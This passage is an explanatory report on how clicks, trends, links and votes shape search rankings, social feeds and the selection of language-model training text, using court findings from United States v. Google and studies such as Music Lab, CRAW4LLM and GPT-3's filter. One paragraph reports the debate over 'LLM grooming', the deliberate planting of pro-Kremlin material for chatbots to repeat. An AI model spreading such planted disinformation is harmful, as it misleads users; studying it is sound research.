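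They report that competitors in earlier competitions on the same data found it helpful to ignore clicks on items that people had displayed only briefly, which gives some support to the usual reading of short visits. Ignoring these clicks should remove some clickbait, since people tend to leave when a page disappoints them, but it would not remove a stunt video that they watch to the end.

Satisfaction with a whole search also differs from the relevance of one result. Fox and colleagues found that the length of a search session and the number of result pages in it indicated how satisfied people were with it. In a 2018 presentation among the trial exhibits, Google staff called the association between people's behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous", and said that Google needed a lot of traffic to draw conclusions because individual cases were hard to interpret.

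### What United States v. Google established

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 the court ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The September 2025 opinion dealt with remedies. Some of these would make Google share data with competitors, so the judge, Amit Mehta, had to examine which parts of Google's ranking system depended on records of user behaviour.

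Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described the main steps in ranking search results under oath, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Google first retrieves tens of thousands of pages that match a query. It then narrows them to a few hundred using many signals, including each page's topic, PageRank and the searcher's location. Machine-learning systems help rank those.

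Navboost is one of the signals that reduce the number of pages. Nayak agreed that it memorises which results people clicked for past queries, and that it covers the previous 13 months. Before 2017 it covered 18 months. The opinion quotes Lehman, who called it "just a giant table", and notes that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to receive as much data as Google collects for Navboost in 13 months. Clicks on a stunt that went viral in March would still be in the table the following March, though Google may give older clicks less weight.

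Nayak repeatedly resisted the suggestion that Navboost selected the results by itself, saying it was by no means the only factor, partly because many pages have no clicks. A table of past clicks is most informative about common queries and popular pages, and is of little use for a query that nobody has made before.

Glue extends the same idea to everything else on the results page, such as images, maps and information panels. According to the opinion, its data include

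- the query, with its language and the user's location and type of device
- the results and other features that Google displayed
- clicks, pointer movements and time spent on the results page
- Google's interpretation of the query, such as spelling corrections and the most important words.

Glue's data include Navboost's. Nayak testified that Glue is one of several signals that help Google decide which features to display.

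RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that matches queries with pages by meaning, so it can find a suitable page that lacks some of the query's words. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores from the company's human raters. It used a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models but produced better results, particularly for rare queries. The raters' scores give it information about quality that does not depend on what people clicked. The court did not determine how much the logs and the scores each contribute.

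The opinion also describes quality and popularity as separate "top-level" signals, which Google combines with others to produce a page's final score. Both signals also help Google decide how often to revisit a page and update its stored copy. The quality signal comes largely from sources other than user behaviour, such as PageRank. Google also tries to keep spam-heavy and pornographic pages out of its index, so some pages are excluded before popularity can affect their ranking.

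The court could establish much less about the popularity signal. Two exhibits suggested that it uses "Chrome visit data", meaning visits recorded by Google's web browser, and the number of links between pages. If so, it might include visits that did not start with a search, such as when someone follows a link from a friend. But the plaintiffs offered no testimony about this, and the court refused to make Google share the signal because of what it called "an uncertain record".

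These findings show that Google uses past clicks in ranking and measures popularity separately from quality, but not how much weight either signal has or how often a popular page outranks a better one.

Search Engine Land, a trade publication for people who try to raise websites' positions in search results, suggested that the exhibits from the case help explain why Google says links are no longer among its top three ranking factors. But one exhibit lists links as one of three "pillars" of ranking, alongside a page's own text and users' behaviour, in no stated order of importance.

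Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) presented the court's remarks about Chrome as information on how Google uses the browser's data. It also warned that statements in court documents do not prove what Google Search uses today, and that they came from people outside Google. The second point is only partly right. Much of the description of Glue came from James Allan, a computer scientist who testified as Google's expert, but the evidence on Navboost came from Nayak and Lehman, who had worked on Google's search engine.

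The court ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, after measures to protect users' privacy, but not the models or the raters' scores. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment in December, names OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies that should have no difficulty renewing their status as qualified competitors. Qualified competitors can therefore use records of what people clicked on Google to help train the search systems behind their AI assistants, but without the human ratings that Google uses alongside those records.

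## Trends and self-reinforcing popularity

Google's table of clicks covers 13 months, so it is slow to reflect something that started this morning. Search engines and social media therefore also track trends, which are popularity signals based on how fast attention is growing.

### Bursts, fresh pages and suggestions

The simplest way to detect a burst is to compare the latest count of searches or posts containing a phrase with its usual count. If people search independently of one another, a phrase that averages *m* searches an hour will normally vary by about √*m*, so a detector can calculate

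*burst score = (searches this hour − m) / √m*

Suppose "penny challenge" averages 4 searches an hour and suddenly gets 40. Its score is (40 − 4) ÷ 2 = 18, far outside normal variation. The same 36 extra searches for "pancake recipe", which averages 10,000 an hour, would score only 0.36. A rare phrase can therefore become a trend from very few extra searches. A practical detector also has to allow for daily and seasonal patterns, such as the rush for pancake recipes before Lent.

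When interest in a topic surges, the pages with the most links and clicks may be out of date. Someone who searches for a small town just after an earthquake there probably wants news, not the population. Search engines therefore give recent pages more weight, since a new page has had little time to collect links or clicks. But the extra weight also lets a page rank high before anyone has checked it or written a better one.

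A burst shows when interest in a phrase began and how fast it is growing, but not why people are interested. Teenagers who want to try a stunt, parents who have heard about it from a school and reporters covering an injury all type the same words. A warning letter to a thousand parents might cause a bigger burst than the original video.

The more often people search for a phrase, the more likely it is to appear in autocomplete, the list of suggestions a search engine shows as someone types (Golebiewski and boyd, *Data Voids*, 2018). At the time, Bing's suggestions for "subway" included menu, coupons and wraps but nothing about trains. Search companies block some suggestions but do not pick the rest by hand. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society, were concerned that a suggestion can influence someone who had no interest in the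 phrase. Each person who accepts a suggestion also adds another search for it, which helps keep it on the list.

### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social media feed has no query to match, so it relies even more on predicting how people will react. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would retweet a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it.

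A feed can combine such predictions by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A kitchen science post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A stunt video with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54, even if most of the replies are warnings not to try it.

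Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the person feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

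The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What people reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
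| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers with a worse opinion of their opponents (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. So the algorithm increased use of the site while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

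When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's roughly twenty tweets by what the participant said they wanted, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, so asking people what they want has its own bias. The study covers a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The researchers also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on polarisation. They did not ask participants whether a tweet was dangerous or false, so the study gives only indirect evidence about viral hazards.

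A newer experiment suggests that a feed can rely less on engagement-based ranking without making people enjoy it less. Northwestern University (2026) describes how the experiment compared three feeds over two months and roughly 20 million posts. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third favoured constructive posts and demoted those that were likely to be toxic or came from people who post constantly. This third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

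### The feedback loop

A ranking based on popularity also changes popularity, because people can only click or share what they have seen. A small model shows how much this matters. Two equally good pages, X and Y, have received *x* and *y* clicks so far. The ranking gives X the following share of new visitors:

*X's share = xᵍ / (xᵍ + yᵍ)*

The exponent *g* sets how strongly the ranking favours the leader. If *g* is 0, each page gets half the visitors, regardless of past clicks. If *g* is 1, each page gets visitors in proportion to its past clicks. If *g* is above 1, the leader gets more than its proportional share.

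In this example, *g* = 2, and 100 new visitors arrive each day and click one page each. X happens to start with 11 clicks and Y with 9. On the first day X's share is 121 ÷ (121 + 81), or 60%. The table continues the calculation, rounding to whole visitors.

| Day | X's share of new visitors | X's total clicks | Y's total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 60% | 71 | 49 |
| 2 | 68% | 139 | 81 |
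| 3 | 75% | 214 | 106 |
| 5 | 84% | 378 | 142 |
| 7 | 90% | 556 | 164 |

After a week, X has more than three times as many clicks as Y because of a two-click lead that Y could just as easily have had. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that X was much better. The totals would be no different if X were the stunt and Y the science experiment, as long as people found them equally attractive.

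With *g* = 1, X would on average keep getting 55% of visitors, so the ranking would preserve its lead without enlarging it. Chance can still create a large gap between the pages. If each page starts with one click and 98 more people choose in turn, with each page's chance of being chosen equal to its share of the clicks so far, every final split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. There is then a 40% chance that one page gets at least 80 of the 100 clicks. If the 98 people tossed coins instead, the chance would be less than one in a million.

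When *g* is below 1, early leads fade. If *g* were 0.8, X would get 54% of the first day's visitors, slightly less than its 55% share of past clicks, and the gap between the two pages would slowly close. Whether popularity entrenches itself therefore depends on *g*.

### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun the web's history to see whether a different page would have become the most popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several histories at once. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

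The site assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

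They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in an order chosen at random for each person. In the second, 7,192 people saw a single column, which the site sorted by downloads in the eight worlds and shuffled in the independent group. Each world had about 700 participants.

In both versions, all eight worlds had a wider gap between hits and flops than the independent group did. A song's success also varied more between worlds than chance differences between groups of independent listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

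Seeing other people's choices mainly changed which songs people downloaded and hardly changed how many. In the first version, people downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each in the eight worlds and 1.1 in the independent group.

The second version combined the effects of visible counts and position bias, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Women made up 36% of participants in the first version and 74% in the second, but this does not affect the main result because each version had its own independent comparison group. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media coverage add to it.

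In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so a large difference in appeal can overcome misleading download counts.

### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Two research groups estimated the equivalent of *g* for web search and reached opposite conclusions. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages present in both downloads. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

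Popular pages might have gained most of the links without search engines, so Cho and Roy used a mathematical model to estimate the engines' contribution. From search logs, they took the number of clicks to fall with the 3/2 power of a result's position, which means that the fourth result gets an eighth as many clicks as the first. They found a similar relationship between PageRank and position, where a page with four times the PageRank ranks eight times higher. Multiplying the two exponents gives

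*visits ∝ popularity^(9/4)*

This corresponds to *g* = 2.25. Suppose 90% of web users like one page and 10% like another. The first would get 9 times as many visits as the second if people found pages only by following links, and 140 times as many if they found pages only through a search engine.

The model predicts that a good new page would take 66 times as long to become popular through search as through links. The page would go unnoticed for almost all of that time, then become popular almost at once. A page that gets its first visitors elsewhere, for example from a viral video, would skip most of the wait.

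Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, compared links with traffic for 28,164 websites. They chose most of the sites at random and added 2,040 of the busiest. Their traffic figures came from users of a browser toolbar from Alexa, a company that measured web traffic. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, with an exponent of about 0.8 over part of the range. With that exponent, a site with ten times as many links as another would get about 6 times the traffic, compared with 178 times under Cho and Roy's exponent.

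Their explanation is that people search for many different things. A real query matches only a small part of the web, and a page competes only with the others that match, whereas in Cho and Roy's model every search returns the same pages in the same order. Suppose each query matches one page in a thousand, at random. When the 500th most popular page on the web matches a query, it has a 61% chance of being the most popular result. If queries matched half of all pages, its chance would be practically zero. The researchers simulated this process using the numbers of results for 200,000 real queries, and closely reproduced the traffic they had measured.

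An earlier version of the paper, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), claimed that search engines spread traffic more evenly than browsing does. The published title refers only to "mitigation" of their bias. McCurley's *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy*, a Google Research study of people's browsing, similarly concluded that search spread attention more evenly than general surfing did, although attention was still highly concentrated.

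The traffic data count against Cho and Roy's prediction for the web as a whole, but they are less decisive about the cause. They include visits that did not come from search, and Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as that people may see less need to link to a site that everyone can find easily. The data also compare different sites at one time and don't track how any site grew.

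Both models may still be right about different searches. Cho and Roy wrote that their model could describe the pages competing for a single query, such as "XML", while Fortunato and colleagues averaged over all queries. Specific queries give obscure pages a chance because few other pages match. "Give me a challenge" matches a huge number of pages, so obscure pages lose most of that chance, and the search is closer to the case Cho and Roy described.

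### When popularity helps

Following the crowd can also save people the effort of examining everything themselves. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used a simulation to find out when this helps. Each item had a quality score between 0 and 1. At each step, the simulated user chose by popularity with probability β and by quality otherwise. Someone choosing by popularity picked an item with a probability proportional to

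*1 / (popularity rank)^α*

At α = 1, the second most popular item gets half as many of these choices as the first, and at α = 2 it gets a quarter. The researchers call α the cost of exploration, because a high value means people rarely look beyond the top few items.

The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with a million choices per run. With many items, the average quality of the chosen items would be about 0.67 if people used only quality and 0.5 if they used only popularity, no better than choosing at random. The best results came from a mixture, with α = 1 and about 40% of choices based on popularity. When people explored widely (α well below 1), using popularity only lowered the average quality. When they stuck to the top few items (α = 2), the ranking settled too early on items that had done well by chance.

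Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, also found that popularity does serious harm under some conditions and is benign under others. In their model, users can recognise the best item within a small random selection. If they make a modest effort to do so and the ranking uses popularity sensibly, the most popular items end up being the best ones.

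These studies measure quality by appeal, which is a problem when the content is a viral hazard. Nematzadeh and colleagues define quality as the probability that people choose an item without knowing how popular it is, and Music Lab measured it in much the same way. Cho and Roy used the probability that a visitor will like a page. By these standards, a dangerous stunt that many people would choose to watch without knowing its popularity is high quality, and a perfect ranking would put it near the top.

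Entrenchment can be useful when the established pages are safe. The usual remedy for it is to give new pages more exposure. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, for example, Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed placing some search results partly at random, because popularity is a poor measure of quality for pages that few people have seen. This would help good new pages, but it would also help new stunt pages unless something else kept them out.

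### Data voids

When a stunt gets a new name, there are no established pages under that name for a new page to compete with. Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for a search phrase with few relevant pages, or mostly bad ones. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas place with about 500 inhabitants. Searching for it mostly brought up automatically generated pages about weather and property, so anyone who wrote a page about the place and did a little search engine optimisation could probably reach the first page of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to look at the second page.

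Most data voids, which are search terms with little relevant content, are harmless because hardly anyone searches for them, but a burst of searches can change that within hours. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that few people had looked up before. As searches surged, people on Twitter and Reddit spread the false claim that the killer belonged to Antifa, a left-wing movement. They got "Antifa" into Bing's or Google's search suggestions and influenced the first page of results.

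Newsweek then reported the rumour under a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and ended by attributing the claim to far-right media. Search engines give news sites extra weight and cut off long headlines, so the results page showed the accusation without the attribution. Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes later published corrections, but Golebiewski and boyd point out that even a headline denying a rumour can help it spread.

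The name of a stunt can create a void in the same way. When somebody coins the name, the only pages that use it are the original video and posts by people who have tried the stunt. A child who hears the name at school and searches for it will find only those pages, because hospitals can't publish advice about a stunt they haven't heard of. The first visitors' clicks then give those pages a ranking advantage over any warning published later.

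News coverage fills some voids quickly. Assembly Fellowship (2020) compared search trends with news coverage and Wikipedia edits, and distinguished these short-lived voids from "long tail" voids, which persist and slowly accumulate bad content. In a later version of their report, Golebiewski and boyd describe how manipulators can exploit outdated terms. Reputable writers stop using an old term before the public stops searching for it, so a new page that uses the term benefits because search engines rank fresh content higher.

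The largest measurement comes from Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They collected 1.4 million search phrases that people had shared on social media and ran them through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Google sometimes places a warning above its results when they are poor, a bad match for the query or changing quickly. About 1% of the searches produced a warning, nearly always for a bad match. Warnings about poor quality appeared for 0.021% of searches in the first round, for 0.015% in the second and for none in the third.

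The average quality of the websites shown had hardly improved in the meantime, going from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many searches that had once carried the warning still returned unreliable sites without it. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise the kind of results that used to get a quality warning, and it flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of all searches, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 of the 1.4 million phrases. That is 29 to 58 times as many as Google had flagged. People who share a search phrase often want others to find something in particular, so the rate for ordinary searches may differ. The researchers rated whole websites, so a dangerous video on a reputable site might not have counted.

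In 2025, researchers began to debate whether data voids also explain false answers from chatbots. The company NewsGuard reported that when it questioned ten leading chatbots, 33% of their answers repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Lawfare attributed this partly to "LLM grooming", the deliberate planting of material for AI systems to pick up.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, blamed gaps in reliable information instead. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Thirteen prompts are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups asked different questions. Both explanations could also be true,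 since planted material is most likely to surface where little else exists.

Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does not solve the problem, because new ones can take their place until somebody publishes something better. For a stunt, that would be a warning from a hospital or fire service that uses the stunt's name, so that people searching for the name can find it. The warning would also draw more attention to the stunt, so it would do more harm than good if few people were searching for the stunt yet.

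## Choosing training text by links and votes

Search rankings can change within hours, but a language model keeps what it learned in pretraining until its developers train it again. Nobody can measure how much each of billions of web pages would improve the model, so developers have often used links and votes to decide which pages to download and which to keep.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

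Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, has been building a free archive of web pages since 2008. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of the archive. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. Leading developers increasingly keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the newest models depend on Common Crawl.

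Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Common Crawl once depended on lists of web addresses from other companies. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost entirely by harmonic centrality, a link measure based on distance.

The crawler gives each domain (roughly, each website) one score, which applies to all its pages. A domain with a higher score is more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler downloads more of its pages. The crawler also prioritises new addresses and ones it has not visited for a while. In August 2023 its database held 25 billion addresses, from which each monthly crawl took about 3 billion. Roughly half of the addresses in a typical crawl had appeared in earlier ones.

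In the four-page web described earlier, links from the warnings gave the stunt page the highest harmonic centrality. The warnings score zero because nobody links to them. A crawler that scored single pages would download the stunt page first and the warnings last. If the crawler scored whole domains instead, a warning on a well-known hospital's site would get the hospital's high score, even if nobody had linked to the warning itself. But a page about the stunt on a famous video site would also get that site's high score.

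Common Crawl's staff prefer harmonic centrality because they find it better than other link measures at avoiding spam. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. Apart from fighting spam, the organisation does little to curate the content. It leaves filtering to the archive's users because some of them, such as researchers measuring hate speech, need pages that contain it.

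The crawl leaves out much of the web. The crawler takes only a sample of each site's pages, even on Wikipedia. Facebook and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, block it. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and many multilingual sites serve it their English version. Baack also warns that automatic selection by links makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included.

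### Do links lead to useful text?

In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested whether following links to popular pages produces good training text. They simulated crawls on a snapshot of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and repeatedly chose 10,000 more from the pages it had discovered, until it had 20 million.

One crawler chose the pages with the most incoming links, and another chose at random. The third used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick the pages whose wording looked most useful for training. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built this classifier for *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a project that compares training sets by training the same kind of model on each.

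Yu and colleagues trained a 411-million-weight model on each crawler's collection and tested each model on 23 tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. For the best case, they rated all 900 million pages with the DCLM classifier and trained a model on a sample from the top 10%. They also let the first two crawlers collect 40 million pages and used the classifier to keep the higher-rated half.

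| How the crawler chose pages | Score | Share of best case | Share after crawling twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 0.156 | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| At random | 0.175 | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| Classifier | 0.213 | 95.3% | – |
| Best case | 0.224 | 100% | – |

Choosing pages by links did worse than choosing at random. The researchers estimated that the link-based crawler would need to collect 96 million pages, 4.8 times as many as the classifier-based crawler, to match it.

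The classifier's 95.3% is partly circular, because the same classifier guided the crawler and picked the text for the best case. This does not affect the first comparison between links and random choice, since neither of those crawlers used the classifier. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. They also counted links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl scores domains, and their simulation left out practical matters such as when to revisit a page.

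Ostendorff (2026), who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, tested harmonic centrality, the link-based measure Common Crawl uses, in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. The study simulated a crawler that could download only 10% of the available pages and used ten classifiers to judge their quality. Depending on the classifier, visiting sites in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them in random order. A crawler that already knew how good each site was would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as random order. Using links therefore collected more high-quality pages than random order according to some classifiers, though far fewer than was possible, and collected fewer than random order according to DCLM's classifier.

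Language explains part of this disagreement. DCLM's classifier gives much higher scores to non-English sites, and a site's language is also related to its centrality. Among English sites alone, central ones scored very slightly higher. But language can't explain why choosing pages by links did worse than choosing them at random in Yu and colleagues' experiment, which used only English pages.

Ostendorff also examined real crawls. Across 5.7 million sites in one crawl from 2024, there was almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully Common Crawl had downloaded a site and the proportion of good pages on it. Ostendorff estimated that the crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl had, and that national and regional news publishers and scholarly archives were especially affected. The estimate assumes that a site's missing pages are as good as the ones Common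 Crawl downloaded.

A simple alternative did much better in simulation. The crawler sampled three pages from each site, then downloaded more from the sites with the best samples. It found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per download as a crawler that treated all sites equally. However, "high-quality" only means that the text passed a classifier, and Ostendorff trained no models on the pages. Central sites may also be useful for discovering new pages, which the simulation did not test.

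Links have also done poorly for choosing among pages already crawled. When Li and colleagues kept only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, their model scored 26.1 out of 100, versus 27.5 without that step. Selecting pages with their best classifier instead gave a score of 30.2.

But links contain some useful information. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on different selections from the same pool of text. Choosing text with a close substitute for PageRank gave an average accuracy of 39.6%, about the same as choosing at random (39.8%). They then scored sites by how often they lie on the shortest chain of links between two other sites. Taking half of the text from the most central sites and half from the least central raised accuracy to 41.4%.

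A classifier that used only the text did better still, with 42.3%, and combining it with the half-and-half method gave 43.8%. Text from the least central sites improved answers to factual questions, while text from the most central ones made them slightly worse. This fits the researchers' idea that obscure sites hold specialised knowledge that famous ones lack, which a developer would lose by always preferring the best-connected sites.

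### Three votes on Reddit

Developers began choosing language-model training text by votes on Reddit, a discussion site where people post links and vote them up or down. OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of good text for GPT-2, released in 2019, but Common Crawl's quality was unreliable and checking pages by hand would have been expensive. According to the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later imitation of OpenAI's dataset, Reddit offered "decentralized curation by design".

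OpenAI built its WebText dataset from pages linked in Reddit posts up to December 2017, using only posts with at least 3 "karma", a score based on votes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes the threshold as "a heuristic for whether people found the link interesting or useful". An expanded version, WebText2, added links from January to October 2018.

A page can be interesting without being useful. People also vote on a Reddit post as a whole, including its title, while WebText kept only the linked page. Suppose a parent posts a link to the penny stunt under the title "Please talk to your kids about this", and three people upvote it. The stunt page then qualifies for the dataset without the parent's warning.

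The threshold did limit the influence of very popular posts. A link with 3 karma qualified just as one with 30,000 did, and OpenAI removed repeated addresses, so extra votes gave a page no extra weight.

OpenAI did not publish WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made a copy called OpenWebText, with about 8 million documents. Gururangan, Card and colleagues found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The largest sources were British and American news organisations, led by the BBC and the Guardian. Reddit's voters had therefore selected a lot of conventional journalism. They were also an unusual group. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

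### GPT-3's filter and mixture

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes two ways OpenAI used this text for GPT-3. OpenAI first filtered Common Crawl by similarity to collections that it considered high quality. Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter as a classifier trained to distinguish those collections from random Common Crawl pages. It gave each word or short phrase a positive or negative weight, added up the weights for a page, and converted the total into a probability that the page was high quality.

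The reference collections included text chosen by Reddit votes, along with books and Wikipedia. A page no longer needed votes of its own, but it was more likely to be kept if it resembled pages that Reddit users had voted for. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI then added the reference collections themselves and sampled them more heavily than their size would suggest. The table shows the final mixture. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The shares of tokens collected are calculated from OpenAI's figures for the size of each source.

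| Source | Tokens collected | Share of tokens collected | Share of training | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2, the text selected by Reddit votes, made up about 4% of the collection and more than a fifth of the training. The table's last column implies that GPT-3 was trained on an average WebText2 token 2.9 ÷ 0.44 = 6.6 times as often as a Common Crawl token. The other columns imply a ratio of 7.9, since drawing 22% of 300 billion training tokens from a source of 19 billion would use each one about 3.5 times. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, so the table is inconsistent.

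The table also shows that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, but only 60% of those used in training. Baack and Burns both make the common mistake of giving the higher figure as its share of the training tokens.

OpenAI chose how much text to use from each source according to its own view of the source's quality. It accepted that repeating some text would make the model fit that text a little too closely, in exchange for better text on average.

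### Whose writing the filter prefers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using OpenWebText in place of WebText. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. These newspapers cover similar subjects, and the researchers could match each school to census data about its area.

Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The newspapers all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample.

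Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

These preferences could disadvantage safety advice, which is often short and addressed to "you". If the effects found for school newspapers held for safety notices, a 200-word notice telling parents what to do about a stunt would score about 23 points lower than an 800-word news story that covered the same subject without such pronouns. Nobody has tested this on real safety notices, and the school newspaper figures may not apply to them.

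The filter also failed to separate reliable news from unreliable news. The researchers scored 9,900 articles from outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in the scores. This is unsurprising because the filter counts words and phrases, and a false story can use the same vocabulary and style as a true one.

The filter's scores also matched other standards of good writing poorly. For essays from an English-language exam, the assigned topic predicted the score far better than the grade did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored well above essays on travelling in groups. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

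Books and Wikipedia also shaped the filter, so Reddit's voters are only partly responsible for these results. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat a text's similarity to popular text as evidence that it is accurate.

### Votes inside later classifiers

Other developers copied the method. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, used OpenWebText2 as its example of high-quality text when it filtered Common Crawl for its dataset, the Pile. Many developers then reused that filtered text. Baack criticises the use of Reddit votes to measure quality because the site's users are fairly similar to one another and include members of toxic communities.

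DCLM's classifier uses votes differently. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them chosen as good examples and half taken from ordinary web text. The good examples were instructions with answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words were typical of the good examples, and the researchers kept the 10% of web pages that it scored highest.

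One study compared several sets of example text for choosing training data by training models with 6.9 billion weights. A set that combined instructions with forum posts, including Reddit users' own explanations, scored highest, at 41.0 out of 100. An imitation of GPT-3's reference collections scored 37.5, and Wikipedia alone scored 35.7. OpenWebText2 alone, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, scored lowest of the four, at 34.7.

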